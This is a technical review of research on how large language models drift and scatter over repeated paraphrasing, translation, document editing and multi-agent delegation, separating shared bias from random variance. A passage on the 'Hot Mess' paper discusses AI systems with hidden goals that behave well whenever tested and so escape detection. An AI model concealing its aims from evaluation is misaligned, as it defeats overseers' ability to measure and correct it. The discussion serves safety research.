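Wang and colleagues had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. They defined periodicity as one minus the average edit distance between each version and the version two rounds earlier, so a value of 1 means that the wording of every version was identical to that of the version two rounds earlier. Periodicity was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

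A text that had stopped changing would also score close to 1, but versions two rounds apart resembled each other more than consecutive ones did, which is evidence of a cycle. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" against "dominating" the minority in rounds 7 and 9, but a "protection" against "overpowering" it in round 8.

A likely reason is that the instruction asks for different wording with the same meaning, and the previous version already meets that request. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and told it to avoid repeating it, the cycle grew to three steps. Other reversible tasks also produced two-step cycles, with a periodicity of 0.87 for translation back and forth, 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style.

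The cycles were hard to break. They survived a random choice among four prompts at every round, and also a rotation among four models. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more but didn't end the alternation before the text turned into nonsense. Further tests on paragraphs weakened the cycles by different amounts:

| Change | Periodicity before | Periodicity after |
|---|---|---|
| A complex prompt that demands more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
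| Synonyms for 5% of the text after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Insertions or deletions in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Even a periodicity of 0.67 indicates a cycle, because versions two rounds apart then differ by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. Picking one of the ten candidates at random, instead of the most probable one, also reduced periodicity, with little loss of meaning. Replicate chains normally sample at random, so they may cycle less than the chains in this study.

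The variety among the ten candidates gives some information about noise. Wang and colleagues measured it with the Vendi score, which is 1 when all candidates are identical. The score fell over the rounds as the model's confidence in its output rose, which suggests that later steps add less scatter than early ones. But the score does not measure how far replicate chains have already scattered. If the first few rounds send replicate chains into different cycles and each chain then repeats itself, V stays at its early value while the candidates within each chain look almost identical.

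A cycle between "safeguard" and "protection" also matters little for most purposes. Wang and colleagues note that after the first paraphrase, the models mostly replaced words or phrases with synonyms. Edit distance counts every such substitution, but the text's embedding might barely change. The large first change is consistent with the earlier concern that the first call restyles human prose in every chain.

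Models can stop rewriting a text if they are allowed to leave it unchanged. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) examines models that repeatedly refine abstracts. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, this took longer and larger fluctuations remained. Wang and colleagues probably saw cycles instead because a request to paraphrase a text, unlike a request to improve it, does not allow the model to return it unchanged.

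If the same input always produces the same output, a chain that returns to an earlier version must repeat everything that followed it. A text that the model leaves unchanged is then a cycle of length one, and the filibuster sentence is close to a cycle of length two. Random sampling lets a chain leave such a loop. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that under repeated rephrasing and translation, some chains returned to a small set of sentences and others kept producing new ones for as long as the experiment ran. Repeating the step could raise or lower the variety of the sentences, depending partly on the temperature and the first sentence.

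### Why small steps do not imply a small spread

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* describes convergence by the size of each change, which decays exponentially towards a constant. The attractor model from earlier shows why this constant can't stand in for V. Once the mean has stopped moving, each chain still keeps a fraction r of its deviation from the mean and receives new noise with mean squared length s². Its mean squared step is then

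(1 − r)²V + s² = 2s²/(1 + r),

because V has settled at s²/(1 − r²). Dividing V by the mean squared step gives

V/(mean squared step) = 1/(2(1 − r)).

For r = 0.5, V equals the mean squared step. For r = 0.9 it is five times as large, and for r = 0.99 fifty times. Chains with a weak pull can therefore scatter widely while each one changes very little from round to round. (Edit distance is not a squared distance, so the formula applies to embeddings or scores.)

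Tacheny's experiment raises the same problem with a different measure. The rewriting chain described earlier used a small model, deepseek-r1:8b, and started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." A second chain of 50 steps started from the same sentence, but at each step the model summarised the text and then negated its main idea. In this second chain, calibrated similarity was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 for consecutive versions and mostly below 0.2 when versions were compared with the first sentence.

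Tacheny calls the first chain contractive and the second exploratory. The first chain's two clusters had dispersions of 0.177 and 0.150, and Tacheny interprets the lower second value as convergence. But this dispersion compares successive versions in one chain, and it excludes steps the algorithm marks as outliers, which were 9 of the 30 steps in the second cluster. The number of clusters also depends on the chosen radius, with five for a small radius, two for a medium one and one for a large one.

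Dispersion along a chain can be low when V is high, and high when V is low. Thirty chains that each settle in a different place have low dispersion in their later steps, but V is high. If the chains instead travel a long way together, each one has high dispersion while V is zero.

The negation result has a further weakness. Tacheny's algorithm adds a version to a cluster only if it is close to the version just before it. If a chain jumped back and forth between two distant ideas, it would fail this check at every step, and the algorithm would find no cluster. Repeated negation might cause such jumps. The reported similarities look irregular, but Tacheny compares each version only with the previous one and with the first. Comparing versions two steps apart, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether the chain wandered or partly alternated.

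A chain that settles for 50 steps may still move away later. Sana and colleagues used BERT to replace one word or word part at a time, and found that some chains stayed with one kind of text for hundreds or thousands of steps and then left it. They also started pairs of chains from unrelated passages, coordinated their random choices as closely as possible, and recorded when the two texts became identical. At high temperatures this happened quickly. At low temperatures most pairs still differed after 10,000 steps, so the texts still depended on where they had started. A rewriting call changes far more than one word, so these step counts don't apply directly to rewriting chains, but 50 rounds could still be too few to show that a chain has settled permanently.

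### Loss of facts in translation chains

Mohamed and colleagues measured how much of a text's content survives repeated translation. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translated English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. The study used six languages and 150 documents from each of three sources (book summaries, film scripts and news). At every round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the English version into individual claims and checked them against the original to calculate a FActScore, the share of claims that the original supports.

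Languages related to English preserved facts best. The score fell slowly with French, German and Dutch, and fastest with Thai. By round 10 of one chain through Thai, a news report about a lorry driver's fine had become a report about a bus that received a $50,000 fine. By round 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation.

Mohamed and colleagues summarise the loss per round as an "average gradient", which ranges from −0.004 for Llama with French on news articles to −0.040 for Mistral with Thai on book summaries. They don't define this number. It can't be the average slope over 100 rounds, because losing 0.04 per round would take the score from 1 to below zero after 25 rounds. In chains that mixed both models and passed through French and Thai, the score was 0.063 at round 10 and 0.04 at round 100. The score therefore fell by about 0.094 per round over the first ten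 rounds and about 0.01 per round over all hundred, but the reported gradient is −0.036. The gradients are useful for ranking languages and models but not for predicting the loss after a given number of rounds.

In the same experiment, the score at round 10 was 0.063 with two intermediate languages and 0.054 with four. This suggests that longer loops lose facts faster, but the extra model calls could explain the whole difference, because ten rounds take 30 calls with two languages and 50 with four.

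FActScore, like a distance from the original, combines drift and diffusion into one number. It also does not penalize omissions. A translation that drops half the facts and keeps the rest correct scores 1, so omitting the ban on newspaper commentary from a brief would not lower the brief's score.

The prompt and the temperature both affected the factual loss. On 30 news articles, a detailed prompt that told Llama not to add, omit or change anything preserved more than the standard prompt or a bare request to translate. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell only in the first two rounds. Little of that early loss can come from random sampling, so it is probably a shift that other runs at the same temperature would share. When models rephrased the articles in English in a separate test, the loss was steadier and had not clearly levelled off by round 100.

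### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have replicated Perez and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest recent studies cover single steps or different kinds of chain.

At least one newer model still shifts different texts in a similar direction after one call. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human revisions of student essays with revisions by gpt-5-mini that used the same expert feedback. In an embedding, the human revisions were small and went in various directions. The model's revisions were larger and mostly went the same way, into a region that no human essay occupied, even when it was instructed to make minimal edits. This shared shift would count towards B² from the first call onwards. The comparison doesn't show how B² grows with depth or how much repeated revisions of one essay would vary. The published plot also shows only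 the embedding's two directions of greatest variance. If the model's shift helped determine those directions, the plot makes the revisions look more closely aligned than they are.

*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier work by Peitek and colleagues in which repeatedly refactored code sometimes alternated between a few variants, depending on the prompt. This resembles the paraphrase cycles, but both concern movement within a chain.

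*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) comes closer to measuring both drift and diffusion, though it studies systems of several models rather than rewriting chains. It uses six independent runs per condition. Every ten rounds, it calculates the cosine distance between a run and its own first ten rounds, and the average cosine distance between different runs at the same time. For vectors of length one, this average equals the estimate V̂ from the previous section. Its standard error halved when the number of runs rose from three to six.

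B² is harder to calculate from the first distance because each run has its own reference vector. If all runs shared one, B² would be twice the average distance from it, minus V. With separate references, this formula can give a negative B². For example, two runs that begin far apart and never move have a distance of zero from their own starts but a large distance from each other. Measuring every run from one shared starting text would fix this, and would also include any movement in the first ten rounds.

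### What the released chains could still show

Perez and colleagues have released all their generated texts, so anyone can calculate B² and V for their chains without new model calls. Their appendix already plots, for each starting text, the mean score of the five chains at every generation and its standard error, SE. For a single property,

V̂ = 5 × SE² and B̂² = (mean − start)² − SE².

B̂² exceeds V̂ when the mean is more than √6 ≈ 2.45 standard errors from the starting value, or about 2.7 if the plotting code divided by five instead of four when it calculated the standard deviation. A reader could look for crossovers by measuring these plots with a ruler.

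Five chains from one text allow only a rough comparison of B̂² and V̂, so a reanalysis should average each over the 20 texts first. If the scatter is normally distributed and B² equals V for every text, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.28V. That is precise enough to tell strong drift from weak drift, but it would locate the crossover only approximately.

The released texts could also answer several questions that the pooled analysis leaves open:

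- **Whether the shifts are shared.** The three-way split from the previous section would work here, with texts in place of tasks.
- **Why the positivity of the Llama 3 chains split into two groups.** Sorting the final scores by starting text would show whether this was drift or diffusion.
- **Whether the pull is constant.** Each model and instruction has 5,000 handoffs. A fit from one generation to the next would give r directly, and r⁵⁰ should match the published slope b if the pull is the same at every step.
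- **How much the first call contributes.** The experimenter could measure displacement from the average text at generation 1 as well as from the human original.
- **Whether replicates cycle together.** Comparing versions one and two rounds apart, within and between chains, would show whether the alternation cancels in the mean.

The answers would describe older models rewriting short texts. They would not show whether the changes matter for a task. To test that, an experimenter could add "rephrase" chains that start from real briefs, then execute the rewritten briefs.

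Mohamed and colleagues' public data can show which shifts are common to many documents, but with one chain per document they can't separate document-specific shifts from random scatter. A second chain per document would allow the pairwise estimates of B² and V, and averaging over 150 documents would make both usable. This would take 30,000 more calls for one model and language. Ghafouri and Ferrara's 100 chains would give much more precise curves, but only for one article. Repeating Tacheny's two loops 30 times each would take only 3,000 calls to a model that runs on a local computer, and would show whether the "contractive" chains all contract to the same place.

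## Do errors in long agent tasks become more systematic or more random?

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding is that a larger share of a single model's error is random when it reasons or acts for longer. This finding is about the length of one run, not the number of handoffs. Studies of long conversations and repeated editing follow a sequence of model calls, but their scores combine B² and V. No published study seems to have run many delegation chains from one instruction and measured the two separately at each depth.

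### Reasoning length and the share of random error

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier reasoning models in summer 2025, and the open Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 samples per question and calculated bias and variance for each question. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance:

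error-incoherence = (sum of V over all questions)/(sum of B² + V over all questions).

At 0, all runs on a question make the same error. At 1, the errors of different runs have nothing in common.

For a single unit test, it follows from the earlier formulas that error-incoherence equals the pass rate p. Over many tests it is the average pass rate, weighted by how often each test fails. In other words, it is the chance that a second run would pass a test that the first run failed. (This gives each task equal weight, however many tests it has.)

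| Task | Measure of length | What happened as length grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | Reasoning tokens | Error-incoherence rose in every model family, at different rates |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems | Actions | Error-incoherence rose for all models |
| Questions about AI safety, multiple choice | Reasoning tokens | Error-incoherence rose, with more noise |
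| The same safety questions, open-ended | Reasoning tokens | Variance of the answers' embeddings rose, with a few exceptions |
| Imitation of an optimisation program | Steps | Error-incoherence rose, but levelled off early in small models |

The first four rows compare questions where the model's runs were short on average with questions where they were long. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had almost the same error-incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones were more accurate. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest as runs got longer, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. The frontier models could state a probability for each answer on GPQA, so they could express doubt without changing their answer from run to run.

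Long questions were also harder, and harder questions produce more mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily mean a larger share of the error is random. If all unit tests had the same pass rate p, error-incoherence would equal p and would fall as the tests got harder. The rise on SWE-bench therefore isn't just a consequence of how error-incoherence is calculated.

### Long and short runs on the same question

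Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at their median length to hold difficulty constant. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

By contrast, a larger reasoning budget, set through the model provider's interface, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A run that happens to be long, perhaps because the model got stuck or changed its mind, is therefore different from one that is long because the user asked for more reasoning.

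One critic has proposed another explanation for the median split. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long argument can support more. Long runs would then reach a wider range of answers because of the question, not because the model becomes less consistent as it reasons.

This effect could be large. Suppose, for example, that 40% of short runs and 40% of long runs choose the correct answer from four options. The other short runs all choose the same wrong answer, while the other long runs are split evenly among the three wrong answers.

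| Runs | Correct | Wrong answers | B² | V | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Long | 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Total error (the Brier score) is 1.2 in both rows because accuracy is equal, but error-incoherence rises by half. The median split can't rule this out, because the length of each run depends on the path the model takes. A better test would interrupt runs at random lengths and ask the model for an answer then.

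### Model size has no consistent effect

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models 5,700 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions.

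They also report evidence from an earlier survey and an optimisation experiment. In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. In the experiment, small transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that follows a mathematical surface downhill to its lowest point. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance.

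The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that the paper's abstract overemphasizes settings in which larger models were more incoherent, because error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most experiments. A co-author of the paper replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three main settings show a clear positive relationship between size and incoherence.

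However, neither of those two settings, the survey and the optimisation experiment, measures repeated runs of a language model on one task. The survey records opinions. In the optimisation experiment, each model always took its most probable output, so repeats from one starting point would be identical. The variance must therefore come from differences between the 4,096 starting points, so it isn't V as defined here. For language models, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that size doesn't reliably make errors more systematic.

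### What a variance share says about goals

Hägele and colleagues connect their measure to the question of whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They conclude that erratic failures, resembling industrial accidents, are more likely. Much of the dispute is about whether the measure supports this conclusion.

The first problem is that error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, doesn't measure how large the error is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but the essay questions why that should reassure anyone about the model's goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer, meanwhile, has an error-incoherence of zero. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors accepted the point about the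 broken model, but replied that the first model would still be safer because any unwanted goal would vary from run to run and over time.

The paper's averaging test shows why reports of variance's share of the error should also give the amounts of variance and bias. For each GPQA question, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini, formed ten separate groups of up to 32 answers, and averaged the probabilities within each group. Variance fell as 1/E, where E is the group size, and bias stayed the same. If variance makes up 60% of the error of a single answer, it makes up 27% for averages of four and 4.5% for averages of 32. A lower share can therefore reflect an improvement (less variance) or a worse result (more bias).

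The essay also criticizes the paper for leaving out models that hide their aims. An author replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the hidden aim affects behaviour during the test, since a model that behaves well whenever it is tested would show no bias. The paper leaves hidden goals for other research.

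Bias doesn't distinguish a wrong aim from a lack of ability either. The small optimisation models ended far from the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different target. Similarly, if every delegation chain drops the ban on newspaper commentary, B² measures the shared loss but not its cause, which could be a preference for broad tasks or an instruction that is easy to overlook.

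In the discussion below the essay, one of the authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also conceded that parts of the text overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues write "error incoherence" instead of "incoherence", describe the results as "a piece of evidence", and add a warning that the framework needs well-defined targets. They dropped the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" but kept the comparison with industrial accidents and the conclusion that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals.

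### Why length is not delegation depth

An agent in the middle of a long run usually still has the original question and its own earlier reasoning in context, but it may become less consistent by exploring too many options. An agent at depth 10 of a delegation chain receives a brief that nine other agents have rewritten, and it may become less consistent because the brief no longer includes a requirement.

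Hägele and colleagues score only the end of each run and compare long runs with short ones. They don't measure B² and V at successive points in the same language-model runs, so their results don't include a growth curve or a crossover depth.

Treating length as depth would also give the wrong prediction for some chains. In the earlier example of a constant push with independent noise, the random share falls from 94% at depth 1 to 20% at depth 64, whereas in the experiments it rises with length. Both trends can occur in one delegation chain if the runs at each step get longer and more erratic while the handoffs push every brief in the same direction. An experiment on delegation should record the length of each agent's run as well as the agent's depth in the chain.

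### Bounded divergence in conversations

Dongre and colleagues followed conversations turn by turn and argue that drift levels off instead of growing without end. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone, then a personal anecdote, and so on. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline.

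At each turn, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test model's word probabilities and GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. The divergence is large if the test model assigns high probability to words that are very unlikely under GPT-4.1.

This number has no direction, so it doesn't separate B² from V. With several replicate conversations, the average divergence would split exactly into a shared part and a random part wherever the conversations have the same history, but their histories differ after the first reply.

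The text can also move steadily away from the original instructions while the divergence between the test model and GPT-4.1 stays bounded. GPT-4.1 reads the same conversation as the test model, so both may go along with a user's request for a chatty tone, for example. Giving GPT-4.1 the user's original goal, as Dongre and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

They also tested reminders that repeated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations. A language-model judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the customer's goal and profile.

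| Model playing the customer | Average divergence, without and with reminders | Judge's score, without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83, 5.39 | 2.84, 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82, 6.38 | 2.86, 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88, 6.07 | 2.69, 3.42 |

Divergence fell by 6–12% and the scores rose by 16–27%. These results are useful evidence that restating a goal helps within a conversation, although the judge might also give higher scores to a reply that only echoes the reminder.

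The evidence for a lower long-run level is weaker. The text describes a consistent downward shift, but in the rewriting task the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. Each estimate probably comes from only seven points, the changes between eight turns, since all the published rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as they would be with seven points.

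The baseline is also unclear. GPT-4.1 should hardly diverge from itself, and the paper gives a value below 0.05, but the fitted level without reminders is 1.8. The theoretical bound also becomes impossible to satisfy when reminders are strong, because it eventually requires the distance from the long-run level to be less than a negative number.

### Rare, severe failures in repeated editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* tests a setup closer to a chain of calls. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents and editing tasks from 52 professional fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every edit has an inverse. For example, one call splits a ledger into a file for each type of expense, and a second call in a fresh session merges the files. After each round trip, a program written for that field compares the document with the original and scores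 it from 0 to 100.

Ten round trips take 20 calls. Each call receives the document that the previous call produced, but its instructions come from the benchmark rather than from another agent.

The study tested 19 models. Five of them show the range among the stronger ones:

| Model | Score after 2 calls | After 10 calls | After 20 calls | Runs with a severe failure by call 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
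| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |

The first three are the frontier models with the 25% average loss mentioned earlier, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. Results after a few calls were a poor guide to results after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two calls but 16 points apart after twenty. In an extended test of four models over 100 calls, the losses slowed but didn't stop.

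Scores varied widely by field. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code with almost no loss, but even the best model reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Four models scored about 6 points lower on average when they could run code and edit files than when they wrote out the whole document. Newer models may soon do better, since the score after 20 calls rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months later.

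The average curves fall smoothly, but in single runs most round trips leave the document nearly intact and a few lose 10 to 30 points or more at once. Severe failures, which the study defines as losses of at least 10 points in one round trip, account for about 80% of all the damage. Stronger models have fewer severe failures and have them later.

To see what this does to a mean and a variance, suppose that each round trip has a probability h of a failure that always does the same damage, of size L, and otherwise changes nothing. After k round trips,

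B² = k²h²L² and V = kh(1 − h)L².

This is the constant push from before, with m = hL and s² = h(1 − h)L². The crossover is at

k* = (1 − h)/h,

whatever the size of the damage. With h = 0.05, it comes after 19 round trips, when the average run has had about one failure. Before that, most runs are undamaged and a few are badly damaged, so most of the squared error is spread, even though every failure is identical.

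If each failure instead damages one of M separate parts of the document at random, the damage points in different directions and partly cancels in the mean. B² is then smaller by a factor of M, and the crossover moves to (M − h)/h, which is 199 round trips with ten parts and h = 0.05. At 20 points per failure, the average run would lose the whole document by about round trip 100, before the crossover, so these errors would look like diffusion throughout.

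B² and V calculated from the benchmark's scores would cross after 19 round trips in both cases, because the score doesn't record which part of the document is damaged.

The share of failed runs is also ambiguous. The 38.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro could mean that the same documents fail every time, or that every document fails in 38% of its runs. The truth is probably in between, because some kinds of edit were harder than others. GPT-5.2, for instance, did worse on edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, than on local changes. Repeating the same sequence of edits on the same document 30 times would show how often the failures fall on the same step.

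### Chance and bias in group decisions

Agents that influence one another can also settle on an answer because of a chance event. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs* studies groups that must choose among several defensible options, none of them correct, such as rival plans for a city budget. A group's agreement could reflect the arguments, a shared bias, or luck.

The paper compares real groups with a simple model in which only chance determines the outcome. Each simulated agent holds a probability for every option, sends the others a message sampled from those probabilities, and adjusts towards the messages it receives, so an early run of similar messages can spread through the whole group. When the agents slightly prefer one option, the model predicts a crossover between "drift" and "selection", which Tanaka uses to mean chance and shared bias. The paper tests the model's predictions in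 naming games with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

We can therefore infer little about V from agreement within a group, because V measures variation between groups. Suppose many groups each choose unanimously between two equally good plans, scored 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the neutral reference point. If half the groups choose each plan, B² is zero and V is 0.25. If 90% choose the second plan, B² is 0.16 and V is 0.09. B², which reflects the groups' shared preference, exceeds V only when more than about 85% of groups choose the same plan.

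This crossover depends on the size of the group, the strength of the preference and how the agents communicate, not on the number of handoffs. The comparison is still useful for delegation, because subagents that discuss a brief before passing it on may agree on one reading within each run but on different readings across runs.

### What each tier of delegation loses

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates how much information a hierarchy of agents loses as findings are passed up. In its model, agents at the bottom discover N findings, and each agent above them summarises what it receives. An agent that receives b findings keeps each one with probability Cb^(−δ), where C is the probability of keeping a finding that arrives alone and δ describes how quickly retention falls as more findings have to fit in the summary.

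With k tiers of equal width, the expected number of findings that reach the top is

Cᵏ N^(1−δ).

Dividing the work differently doesn't change the effect of crowding, because narrower tiers must be deeper to handle the same N. Each extra tier only multiplies the result by C again.

Agents in lower tiers must also understand their briefs. If μ is the probability that a brief leads to work on the right task, each extra tier multiplies the result by Cμ. He estimates C = 0.571 and μ = 0.939, so Cμ = 0.536. A two-tier system would then deliver 53.6% of what a single agent delivers, a three-tier system 28.7%, and a four-tier system 15.4%.

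Neither number comes from a direct test of repeated delegation. The value of C comes from He's study of research agents that received search results. When a search returned only one result, the agent's next message mentioned it 57.1% of the time. This measures how one agent handles a search result, not how a manager handles a subagent's report. An agent may also leave out a result because it is useless, in which case C overstates the loss of useful information.

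To estimate μ, He used 1,012 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in which annotators had marked coordination failures. The annotations cover whole runs, not single briefs, so He inferred the failure rate per brief from how failures increase with the number of handoffs. Only two of the five systems varied enough in the number of handoffs to be informative, and one of those gave weak evidence. The estimate of μ ranges from 0.900 to 0.977, depending on the method and on which failures count. A run that goes wrong may also need more handoffs, which would make each brief look less reliable than it is.

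Hierarchies still have a benefit in He's analysis, because an error in a subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes, while an error in the top agent's context stays. With 1,000 findings and three tiers, the top agent receives 10 items instead of 1,000, so it has fewer chances to pick up a lasting error. After weighing this benefit against the lost findings, He finds that two or three tiers work best.

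The per-tier loss has no direction because it measures how many findings survive, not which ones. An average survival rate of 53.6% could mean that every run loses the same findings, such as all those that contradict the user's expectations, or that each run loses a different random selection. Repeating the work recovers none of the lost findings in the first case, but in the second, three independent runs would together recover about 90% of all findings.

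Calculating a crossover from these survival rates would repeat the pass/fail mistake described earlier. Survival relative to a single agent falls below one half at three tiers, so B² would appear to exceed V there whatever caused the losses. Measuring how B² and V actually compare would require running the same hierarchy many times on the same task and recording which findings reach the top in each run.
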